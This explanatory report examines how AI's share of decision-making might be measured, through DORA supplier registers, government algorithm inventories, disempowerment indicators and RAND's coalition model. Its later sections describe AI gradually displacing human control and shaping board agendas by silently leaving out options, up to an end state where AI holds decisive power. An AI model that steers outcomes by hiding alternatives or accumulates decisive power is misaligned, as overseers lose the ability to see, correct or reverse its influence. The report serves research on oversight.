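The authorities published their first list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list also includes data centre operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology. Several of the cloud companies also sell access to AI models, but the authorities assessed them as suppliers of technology in general.

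One of the three authorities serves as Lead Overseer for each critical supplier. The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes, and can impose daily penalties if the supplier does not cooperate with an inquiry. The supplier may reject a recommendation but must explain why. If the supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend use of the service or end their contracts.

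DORA therefore records how much the sector depends on a supplier and gives authorities some power to act on what they find. But it sets no limit comparable to British Columbia's cap on new disturbance, so a critical supplier can keep signing up banks.

There are reasons not to cap a supplier's share. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) points out that well-resourced suppliers can make banks more resilient, and that a bank with too many suppliers may find its technology hard to manage. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, is more concerned about combinations of risks, such as when banks rely on a few suppliers for critical work and cannot easily replace them.

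### An illustration: ten banks and three suppliers

In a hypothetical example, ten banks of equal size use AI to assess loan applications. Eight buy it from supplier A, one from supplier B and one from supplier C. Each bank reviews its own contract and passes, because it finds that its supplier is reliable, that it can audit the service and that it could switch to another supplier.

A supervisor who combines the ten registers can calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration. The supervisor squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results:

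80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600

The index would be 1,000 if every bank had a different supplier and 10,000 if they all had the same one. No single bank's file has the shares needed to calculate the figure of 6,600, because each bank knows only its own supplier.

The banks' plans for switching have the same weakness. If B and C could each take on two more banks at short notice, any one of A's customers could truthfully report that it had an alternative. But if A failed, all eight of its customers would need to switch at once, and B and C could take only four of them.

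The index also depends on whether the supervisor counts direct suppliers or the models their products use. If B and C built their products on A's model, all ten banks would depend on that model, and the index would be 10,000 for models but 6,600 for direct suppliers. The Financial Stability Board considers these indirect links among the hardest parts of the supply chain to assess.

Banks can also run "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers does not depend on a supplier to keep the service going, but ten banks that run the same model could still make the same mistakes. The Financial Stability Board notes that banks often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so a register of contracts may omit these models.

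### What authorities know about AI in finance

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members about how they monitor firms' use of AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption, usually through surveys of firms, which were often voluntary. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

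Authorities also define AI differently, and firms classify the same arrangement in different ways. A bank that buys a model and adapts it may report it as either "third-party" or "internally developed". In the example of ten banks, if four of A's eight customers reported their adapted versions as their own, A's share would appear to be 40 per cent and the index would fall from 6,600 to 2,200, even though the banks depended on A as much as before.

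Authorities have made the most progress in monitoring reliance on suppliers, partly because they already had rules on outsourcing. But the Financial Stability Board found that only a few authorities assessed how critical AI services were, and those few usually relied on the firms' own judgment. It also found little evidence that authorities examined in depth whether firms could replace their AI suppliers.

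Authorities know less about whether common models make firms behave alike. Few collected data on this, and the Financial Stability Board acknowledged that direct measures were unavailable. It suggested counting how many firms use each popular model, which would at least show where common errors could arise. It also cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume and in how much share prices varied. Outages interrupt many investors at once, so they can provide evidence of a shared dependence that would be hard to find in any one investor's records. But they don't show whether investors followed the AI's advice or only used it to gather information.

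The UK has some of the best public data. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) follows surveys it carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority in 2019 and 2022. Outside suppliers implemented 33 per cent of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common model providers accounted for 44 per cent of firms' mentions of model providers, up from 18 per cent. These figures count uses of AI and mentions of suppliers, so a tool that summarises meetings may count as much as one that decides thousands of loans. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of the uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly important to their business.

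Surveys also depend on how well firms understand their own technology. According to the Bank of England, about half of the firms that responded in 2024 said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used. The Financial Policy Committee therefore plans to combine the survey with information from supervisors, market participants and a forum called the AI Consortium. It wants to use this monitoring to judge whether and when the financial system needs more safeguards.

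Surveys every two or three years will struggle to keep up with AI adoption. The June consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reported that adoption seemed to have accelerated since 2024. The final version, published in October, contains 12 voluntary practices for financial firms, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

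The June draft asks firms to manage their reliance on AI suppliers "at the individual financial institution", including at group level, and encourages them to take part in joint exercises with suppliers. This division of work is reasonable, since a bank cannot inspect its competitors' contracts. But ten banks could all follow the guidance perfectly and still have an index of 6,600, and it would be up to the authorities to notice.

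Other official warnings in 2026 concerned different risks from AI. The Bank of England warned in its latest Financial Stability Report about high expectations for AI companies, borrowing and cyberattacks, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of England warns AI could become a growing source of financial system risk*. In August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets could fall in a disorderly way and that frontier AI posed risks. An investor can lose money on AI companies without handing any decisions to AI, so monitoring these risks would not measure how much is delegated to AI.

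### Why dependence on suppliers does not measure delegation

The concentration index shows how banks divide their business among suppliers. It does not show how much of the banks' work the AI does. The same ten banks could have any of these arrangements:

| Suppliers | How staff use the AI | Concentration index | Loan decisions settled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banks use A, one uses B and one uses C | They judge most applications themselves | 6,600 | 10% |
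| Eight banks use A, one uses B and one uses C | They rubber-stamp most recommendations | 6,600 | 90% |
| Each bank uses a different supplier | They rubber-stamp most recommendations | 1,000 | 90% |

The first two arrangements could involve identical contracts, so DORA's registers would not show the difference between them. The third would probably worry a macroprudential supervisor less than the first, even though AI settles nine times as many decisions in it, because no single failure could affect most of the banks.

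Financial supervisors also have a different idea of reversibility. They consider a service substitutable if a bank can get it from someone else, even if people could not take the work back. For important uses of AI, the Financial Stability Board's June draft would allow a bank's exit plan to provide for either switching to another AI supplier or continuing the service manually.

A bank could therefore dismiss all its loan officers, keep two other AI suppliers on standby and have an excellent exit plan. Customers could still get loans if one supplier failed, but nobody at the bank could assess an application without AI. Better backup arrangements may even encourage delegation, since they make it safer for a bank to hand more of its work to AI.

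Financial authorities have proposed some indicators that come closer to measuring delegation. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board suggested monitoring how far firms rely on automated decisions and how far people remain involved. The 2026 draft advises firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations unchanged. DIGIT reports that the final version also identifies the loss of staff skills as a risk. Together, these indicators could provide much of the information needed to estimate a bank's delegated share and judge whether the bank could reverse the delegation.

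However, the Financial Stability Board proposed monitoring automated decisions to detect faulty models and poor management. A bank with accurate, well-managed AI could report a very high share of automated decisions without giving its supervisor a reason to object. The June draft also accepts that once a firm uses many AI agents, people cannot monitor their decisions in real time. It allows AI to do some of the monitoring, though firms and individuals would remain accountable.

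A high delegated share could still become a concern for financial stability. The Bank of England thinks widespread use of autonomous AI could bring significant additional risks. The Financial Stability Board says AI may be more likely to push markets in the same direction when there are no people to intervene. A macroprudential authority might therefore require human decisions in some markets, but it could also reduce the danger by getting banks to use more varied AI. Ten models that make different mistakes might make lending more stable than one model would, even if people made no more of the decisions.

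Supervisors could measure how much finance delegates to AI by adding a few questions to DORA's registers. For each important function, a bank could report how many decisions it made, how many of those it left to AI, and how many it could still make if it had to go a month without AI. Supervisors could then add up the answers across banks and track the totals from year to year. Government and the rest of the economy would need separate measures.

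The answers would be harder to verify than a list of contracts. A supervisor can compare a bank's contract with the supplier's copy, but would have to study a sample of decisions to find out how many the staff had rubber-stamped. Supervisors would also have to make some banks work without AI for a while, because a bank can easily overestimate how many loans its staff could still assess.

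## Counting AI's share: government inventories and economy-wide indicators

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands publish lists of the AI or other algorithms that their public offices use. These lists are broader than DORA's registers of contracts because they describe what each tool is for, and they grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Like the EU's database of high-risk systems, they count tools or uses of tools. One entry may cover ten decisions a year or ten million, so the number of entries doesn't measure how much government work has passed to AI.

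### The US inventory

US federal agencies must report their AI "use cases" every year, meaning the particular purposes for which they develop, buy or use AI. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the reports into one inventory. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

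Estimates of the growth in federal AI use cases from 2024 to 2025 differ widely. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 per cent, from 1,757 use cases in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, which implies about 2,130 in 2024. Their totals for 2025 are almost the same, so the difference comes from the 2024 count.

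More than a quarter of the increase Brookings found came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425. NASA said its actual use of AI had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It had started to include research uses that it previously left out.

The number of entries an agency lists is also a poor guide to how many decisions it makes with AI. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, has only about 33 entries. Brookings found that 17 of them support services to the public and benefits processing. NASA has 13 times as many entries, mostly for research.

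OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in, including the AI's purpose, expected benefits, outputs, supplier and starting date. For deployed uses it classifies as "high-impact", the agency must also report on matters such as testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals. No field records how many decisions the AI contributes to, how often staff override it or how long they take to review its output.

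The guidance also lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI only once each, however many offices have them. These include writing first drafts of documents and briefings, summarising long reports and generating code. OMB considers it impracticable to list every instance, which is reasonable when AI comes with ordinary office software. But a department where AI drafted every briefing could report this in a single line. FedScoop quotes an OMB official who said more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The AI that reaches the most staff may therefore take up very little of the inventory.

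The high-impact label should identify the uses that matter most to the public. Under the Biden administration, the stricter rules applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome that affected rights or safety. The Trump administration applies them only if AI output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years and found 32 that had lost their stricter classification. In more than half of these cases, the agency explained the change by saying that AI was not the principal basis for the outcome.

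An agency can say that the principal basis for a decision is its employee's judgment, even if the employee approves whatever the AI recommends, which makes the delegated share hard to measure. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process. The narrower "principal basis" test may also exempt a lot of hiring. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

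Brookings found that even among the uses that agencies label high-impact, more than 85 per cent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about risks. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research.

Researchers may not be able to fill these gaps later from the agencies' files. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Relying on the output in a decision may create one, but agencies may destroy some of these records as soon as they no longer need them. An agency that wants to know in 2030 how its staff used AI in 2026 would therefore have to decide now to keep the evidence.

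### The British and Dutch registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing algorithmic tools, and the completed records are published on a public website. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 records in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports 125 by April 2026. Much of this growth came from clearing a backlog, because the government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools it had identified in its departments that March.

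British records can come much closer to measuring delegation than American ones. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) includes fields for how often staff use a tool, how people review its output and how the office did the work before. The guidance illustrates them with a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the allocations and can override them, and the council counts the overrides and successful appeals. The old process relied heavily on one employee's knowledge, which would help somebody judge whether people could take the work back.

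However, these are free-text fields, so one department might give a number of decisions where another writes "daily", and such answers can't be added up. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the government launched a new version of the standard in May 2025 and in March 2026 evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. A record can increase both without containing any figures on delegation.

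Published numbers can also be hard to interpret. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to find possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter saying that the model identified around 7,000 requests over three years that staff then reviewed and rejected. The figure leaves out the requests that the model flagged and staff approved, so readers can't tell how often staff overrode the model. The rate would be about 1 per cent if the model flagged 7,100 requests, but 90 per cent if it flagged 70,000. The lower rate might be a sign of rubber-stamping.

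The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the Department for Work and Pensions now withholds information about algorithms that it used to disclose. The government also does not know how many AI tools it has. Murray (2026) acknowledged in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that there was no single mandatory system for counting every tool in operation. A team that requests money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record, which gives the government one good way to enforce the standard. The government could use the same control to demand figures.

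The Dutch Algorithm Register is larger, with 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July (Algorithm Register, *Dashboard*, 2026). The register includes simple software as well as AI. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first (Algorithm Register, 2026).

The Dutch register also grows both when organisations adopt new algorithms and when they register existing ones late. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 organisations had used 433 AI systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. By June 2026 Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht had joined the register but published none. That difference probably reflects each city's progress in registering its algorithms more than how much it has automated.

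The total also depends on how organisations group their algorithms. The Dutch tax administration had dealt with 39 algorithms but combined some of them and published 35 entries, according to a parliamentary paper available on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's website for official publications. Grouping related algorithms makes the register easier to read and would not distort a measure based on decisions.

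### Indicators for the economy and the state

Government registers leave out the private sector, where most work takes place. Kulveit and colleagues proposed several society-wide indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these are still proposals.

Statisticians have long measured how much of GDP goes to workers. In the United States, this share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share separately from those of labour and capital. National accounts do not show AI's share because they normally count income from software as income from capital. A fall in labour's share could mean that AI was replacing people, but it could also result from other machinery or from companies' greater power over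 prices and wages.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of GDP could be misleading, because GDP measures what people pay. Suppose an agency's caseworkers settle a million claims at £20 each, and AI then takes over the work at a penny a claim. The agency's spending on this work falls from £20 million to £10,000. AI now settles every claim, but its contribution to GDP is tiny. The cheaper AI becomes, the more this indicator could understate what people have delegated to it.

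No statistical agency appears to publish the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. To measure this, an agency would have to define "major" and find out who really made each decision. Board minutes would show that the directors approved an acquisition, but not whether they had judged it themselves or accepted an AI's analysis. The agency could survey the directors, but they have good reasons to claim they exercised judgment.

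Unsupervised spending might be easier to measure. Banks and payment companies could label transactions that AI agents start, just as they distinguish online purchases from those made in shops. They would also need to know whether a person had approved the payment. If a company gives its purchasing agent a monthly budget of £50,000, statisticians would have to decide whether approving the budget counts as supervising each purchase.

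Researchers can already measure the complexity of legislation. In 2014 Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito compared parts of the United States Code by their structure, language and cross-references. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using complexity as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. But laws became complex long before AI, and a lawmaker with a good AI assistant may understand a complicated bill better than one who reads a simpler bill alone. A rise in complexity would therefore be a reason to investigate how lawmakers work, but only weak evidence of anything else.

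Kulveit and colleagues also recommend tracking how changes in one part of society affect another. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. People can use AI to write thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation. Each comment may be harmless, but the agency can't read them all, so it may need AI to sort them. The agency's inventory would then gain one entry for the sorting tool, but would not record the increase in comments that made it necessary. Tracking the number of submissions per official might give an earlier warning.

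### Existing indices

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the gradual disempowerment thesis, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society alongside recent news, which could make trends easier to notice. However, it relies on others to measure the right things, and nobody appears to have done so for corporate decisions or unsupervised spending.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a more ambitious measure, which would track how AI changes the distribution of power among groups such as technology companies, governments and civil society. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would consider what each group's power rests on, the means it uses, whom or what it can affect, and how strongly.

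This avoids the common mistake of measuring power only by resources such as money. But the index is still a concept. Kim and colleagues concentrate on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps for building an index in a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre. They recommend that experts and affected groups choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and discussion.

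The index would also measure something somewhat different from gradual loss of control. Kim and colleagues deliberately measure the power of groups of people and organisations, not that of algorithms themselves. The index should show if influence shifted from governments to AI companies, but if every group handed over its decisions to AI at a similar pace, the differences between groups might hardly change. To detect this, the index would need an additional measure of how much each group could still decide for itself, or a coalition measure of which groups could settle an outcome without the others.

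For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic uses software to sort large numbers of conversations with its Claude models by type of work. The index classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if, for example, the user learns from Claude or works with it to improve the result. In the first edition, in February 2025, Kunal Handa and colleagues classified 57 per cent of use as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. The September edition that year found automation in 77 per cent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

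Companies often build Claude into their software to run a process without a person in the conversation, so an index based only on chats would miss much of the delegation. Even together, the two sources cover only one company's models.

The split also leaves out the total number of conversations. If automation stays at 43 per cent while conversations grow from one million to ten million, automated conversations rise from 430,000 to 4.3 million. Nor does the split show what share of any function AI performs, because the data exclude work that people do without Claude. If a bank decided 99 per cent of its loans by hand and automated the rest, only the automated 1 per cent could appear in the data.

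### Why adoption is not the same as disempowerment

Suppose somebody overcame these difficulties and showed that AI now wrote all of the world's computer code. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, argues that this would not necessarily mean programmers had lost power in any important sense. Many would be glad that AI was doing so much valuable work for them. The post objects that most proposed measures do not distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among open research questions.

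The objection also applies to the delegated share. A member of parliament with one assistant and three days to read a 900-page budget might read perhaps 100 pages and vote with their party on the rest. With AI, they can search the whole budget for cuts to hospitals in their constituency, check the passages it finds and propose an amendment. AI has done almost all of the reading, but the member has more influence over the budget than before. In a reply to the post, one reader compares such technology to a musical instrument, which lets a composer create music that would be impossible with the voice alone.

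One remedy is to measure power directly. The post cites a formal definition from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which power is roughly the average ability to achieve many different goals, rather than success at the current one. A simplified example with invented scores shows why this matters. A benefits office carries out policy A, but after an election it might have to carry out B, C or D. Each score, from 0 to 1, shows how well the office could carry out one of these policies.

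| Who settles the claims | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI that the office cannot easily change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AI that the office can easily change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With either AI, the delegated share is 100 per cent and claimants get a better service under the current policy. But the government becomes less able to choose a different policy with one AI and more able with the other. A measure of adoption would give the same result for both.

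Turner and colleagues' formal definition of power assumes that whoever holds power will choose the best action for their goal. The post illustrates the weakness of this assumption with a remote control for the universe. The definition would count the remote as enormous power even if its buttons were unlabelled, but an owner who doesn't know what the buttons do doesn't have much power. The post therefore also suggests asking how well people can predict what the AI will do. By this test, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who enters prompts and picks the best of the resulting images.

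Researchers could also interview people who use AI in a given sector or ask them whether they feel disempowered. Such surveys are cheap and might reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Self-reports are less reliable where people don't notice how much the AI influences them, as in hiring experiments where participants adopted a simulated AI's racial preferences. Another suggestion is to test for rubber-stamping by planting errors that a reviewer should catch. One commentator supports such tests but warns that they focus on failures that are easy to anticipate. They could miss cases where an employee notices an error but stays silent for fear of liability, or reports it to a manager who responds too slowly.

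A high share of work delegated to AI doesn't prove disempowerment, but adoption is still worth measuring because the same use of AI can empower one person and weaken another. Programmers who let AI write their code may each get more done, yet together lose bargaining power if their employer no longer needs most of them. The director of a benefits office may gain a flexible tool while the office loses caseworkers who could have refused to carry out an unlawful policy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose implicit control over institutions that stop needing them. Interviews with satisfied users would not detect this, so adoption figures are necessary, along with evidence of what people can do without the AI.

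### What one usable entry would record

A register could provide much of this evidence if each entry covered a function instead of a tool. Each entry would need to give the number of decisions, the share delegated to AI, how often staff override the AI, how long they spend on each review, and whether people could resume the work. The following entry, with invented figures, is for an agency that decides new claims for unemployment benefit.

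| What the entry records | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Settled by AI alone | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Signed by staff after an AI recommendation | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Settled by staff without an AI recommendation | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Signed recommendations that staff rubber-stamped | 40% | 75% |
| Delegated share | 45% | 83% |
| Recommendations that staff overrode | 9% | 2% |
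| Median time per review | 6 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Normal workload that staff could handle without AI | 70% | 20% |

The delegated share for 2030 is the 700,000 claims that AI settled alone plus the 300,000 recommendations that staff rubber-stamped, divided by 1.2 million. To estimate rubber-stamping, auditors could take a random sample of recommendations, check whether the caseworker opened the claimant's documents, and ask what the decision was based on. The sample could be fairly small. If staff had rubber-stamped 300 of 400 sampled recommendations, the delegated share would probably be between 82 and 85 per cent. The agency's software could supply most of the other figures automatically.

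A fall in the override rate from 9 to 2 per cent could mean that the AI had improved or that staff had stopped checking it. The shorter reviews make the second explanation more likely, but experienced staff may have become faster. Planted errors would help show which explanation is right, since attentive reviewers should still catch most of them even if the AI rarely makes mistakes of its own.

To test whether people could resume the work, the agency could have a random tenth of its caseworkers spend two weeks deciding only old claims, without AI. Using old claims would avoid delaying payments and let the agency compare the results with carefully checked decisions. If the group handled 920 claims to an acceptable standard, the whole staff could handle about 9,200, or a fifth of the 46,000 that the agency normally decides in two weeks. The agency should also record how long its last policy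 change took to put into effect, because showing that staff can run the old process by hand would not show whether a new government could still change the rules.

Other functions would need different units. A ministry that drafts laws might count clauses instead of claims, and its auditors would have to check whether officials could explain why each clause was there. The register would be useful even without combining these units into one total. A government that published separate entries for benefits, tax, policing and legislation could show how the delegated share had changed in each, and where people could no longer do the work.

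## Measuring who can decide without whom: RAND's coalition model

A register of decisions suits an office that settles thousands of similar claims better than it suits a company board, which may make only 20 decisions a year, one of which may matter more than all the others combined. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure for group decisions. They examine which members could settle an outcome without the others, and how this changes as AI joins the group. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation.

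### Decisive coalitions

The model uses social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) defines as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreed preference settles the outcome whatever the others want. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any four directors who agree form a decisive coalition. If one left the coalition, the other three would still win.

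A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. The five-member board has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how widely the power to settle outcomes is spread
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, which may consist of people, AI or both

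### An illustration: a five-seat board

Suppose the board replaces its directors with AI one at a time, and each AI director gets a full vote. The table shows the number of minimal coalitions after each appointment.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
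| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The second and third appointments each replace one person and lower the human share of the votes by 20 percentage points. After the second, the three remaining people can still outvote the AI directors if they all agree. After the third, the AI directors can decide alone, and the two remaining people need an AI director's vote to pass or block anything. A reviewer who asked only whether the newest AI director was as good as the person it replaced would have no reason to treat the third appointment differently from the second.

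Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, even when AI holds all five seats, so the change shows only in who the members are.

Composition can also mislead if an auditor reduces it to a percentage. On a council of 101 members, a single AI member would belong to just over half of the minimal coalitions, although the 100 people could easily outvote it. A more useful measure is how many more seats could pass to AI with people still able to decide by themselves. That number is 49 on the council, but only one on a five-seat board that already has one AI director.

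### Fewer people and AI members

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI gains decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide.

Replacing a director with AI combines disenfranchisement and enfranchisement, but each can also happen alone. For example, a board might cut its five seats to three because software now prepares most of its work. No AI would have a vote, but any two of the remaining directors could make a decision that used to require three.

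Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has added an AI member to its board without presenting it as a replacement for anyone. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduces the AI, SKAI, as an independent director "with voting rights". SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It first took part in a meeting that reviewed nine months of the fund's results, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. The fund's website lists seven people on the board alongside SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*).

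Suppose that SKAI's vote counts like any other, that proposals need a majority of all eight members, and that the chair has no casting vote. Without SKAI, the seven people would need four votes to pass a proposal. With SKAI, the board would need five, so SKAI could block a proposal that four people support and three oppose. A majority of the people could therefore no longer be sure of getting its way, even though the growth of the minimal coalitions from four members to five might make power look more widely shared.

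### Why a count of seats misses agenda control

AI can influence a vote without having one. Suppose five human directors must decide how to expand a service, and they rank the options like this:

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Hire staff | Buy software | Use a contractor |
| Two | Buy software | Use a contractor | Hire staff |
| One | Use a contractor | Hire staff | Buy software |

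A majority of the board prefers hiring to software, software to the contractor, and the contractor to hiring. The board votes on two options, then puts the winner against the third. If AI sets the agenda and starts with hiring against software, hiring wins but then loses to the contractor. If the first vote is software against the contractor, hiring wins in the end, and if it is the contractor against hiring, software does. The AI could therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the order, while the board kept all ten of its all-human coalitions.

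The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that they are part of a wider problem. When there are more than two alternatives, no procedure based on people's rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- it works whatever people's preferences are
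- it always produces a consistent ranking
- it respects unanimous preferences
- it compares any two options without regard to the others
- it has no dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always prevail

In cases like the board's, majority votes between pairs of options don't produce a consistent ranking, so the outcome can depend on the order of the votes.

Cycles seem to be fairly rare in practice, but AI can control an agenda without them by leaving out an option. Even if all five directors would prefer a fourth option, they cannot choose it if it is missing from their papers. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, calls this pathway "practically invisible" because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

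Milder forms are already part of office work. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. Both approve the final decision, but AI has already decided which candidates or suppliers deserve attention. US agencies also use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. This could affect which objections officials notice.

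An auditor could detect some agenda control by examining what the AI left out. Suppose an AI reduces 200 bids for a contract to a shortlist of five. The auditor could pick 40 of the 195 rejected bids at random and ask the directors to compare them with the winning bid, without showing them the AI's ranking. If the directors preferred four of the 40, the AI had probably left out about 20 bids that they would have preferred to the winner. This method requires a complete list of the options, which exists for bids but not for the strategies a company might have pursued.

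People could also restrict the agenda before AI fills it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how a group can derive collective consent from the consent of its members. The group agrees which options to exclude as indefensible, rather than picking a winner. The operators of an energy grid, for example, decide which actions software may take without human approval. The AI could still leave good options off the agenda after such limits have excluded the bad ones.

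### The end state

Different groups usually decide different things. On a large board, one committee may decide pay and another the accounts. Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of eroding agency as one in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Social choice theorists already called a unique minimal decisive group an oligarchy, as Eisermann notes in *Arrovian Juntas* (2018). In the voting systems that Eisermann analyses, each member of the oligarchy has a veto.

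This definition does not by itself distinguish control by AI from control by people. Five human directors who can act only unanimously have one minimal coalition, which consists of all five. A board of five AI directors that decides by majority vote has ten minimal coalitions, so it does not meet the definition of the formal end state, even though no person has a vote. To recognise disempowerment, researchers would need to know who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

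A concentration of power does not have to be permanent either. If shareholders can still dismiss an all-AI board and find competent people to replace it, they have not lost control for good. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never recover from an end state in which AI was in control: the AI would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. All three concern the world outside the coalition model.

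### Participation thresholds and tests of reversibility

Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop agency evaluations for AI, because existing tests assess capabilities, safety and alignment but not AI's effects on human decision-making. These evaluations would measure when AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the alternatives that people see. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could apply to each new model.

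A model's effect depends heavily on the role an organisation gives it, so a test before release can't show how many votes it will eventually have. But such a test could show how the model prepares decisions for others. For instance, testers could give it 20 options to summarise and check whether it tends to leave out the same kind of option.

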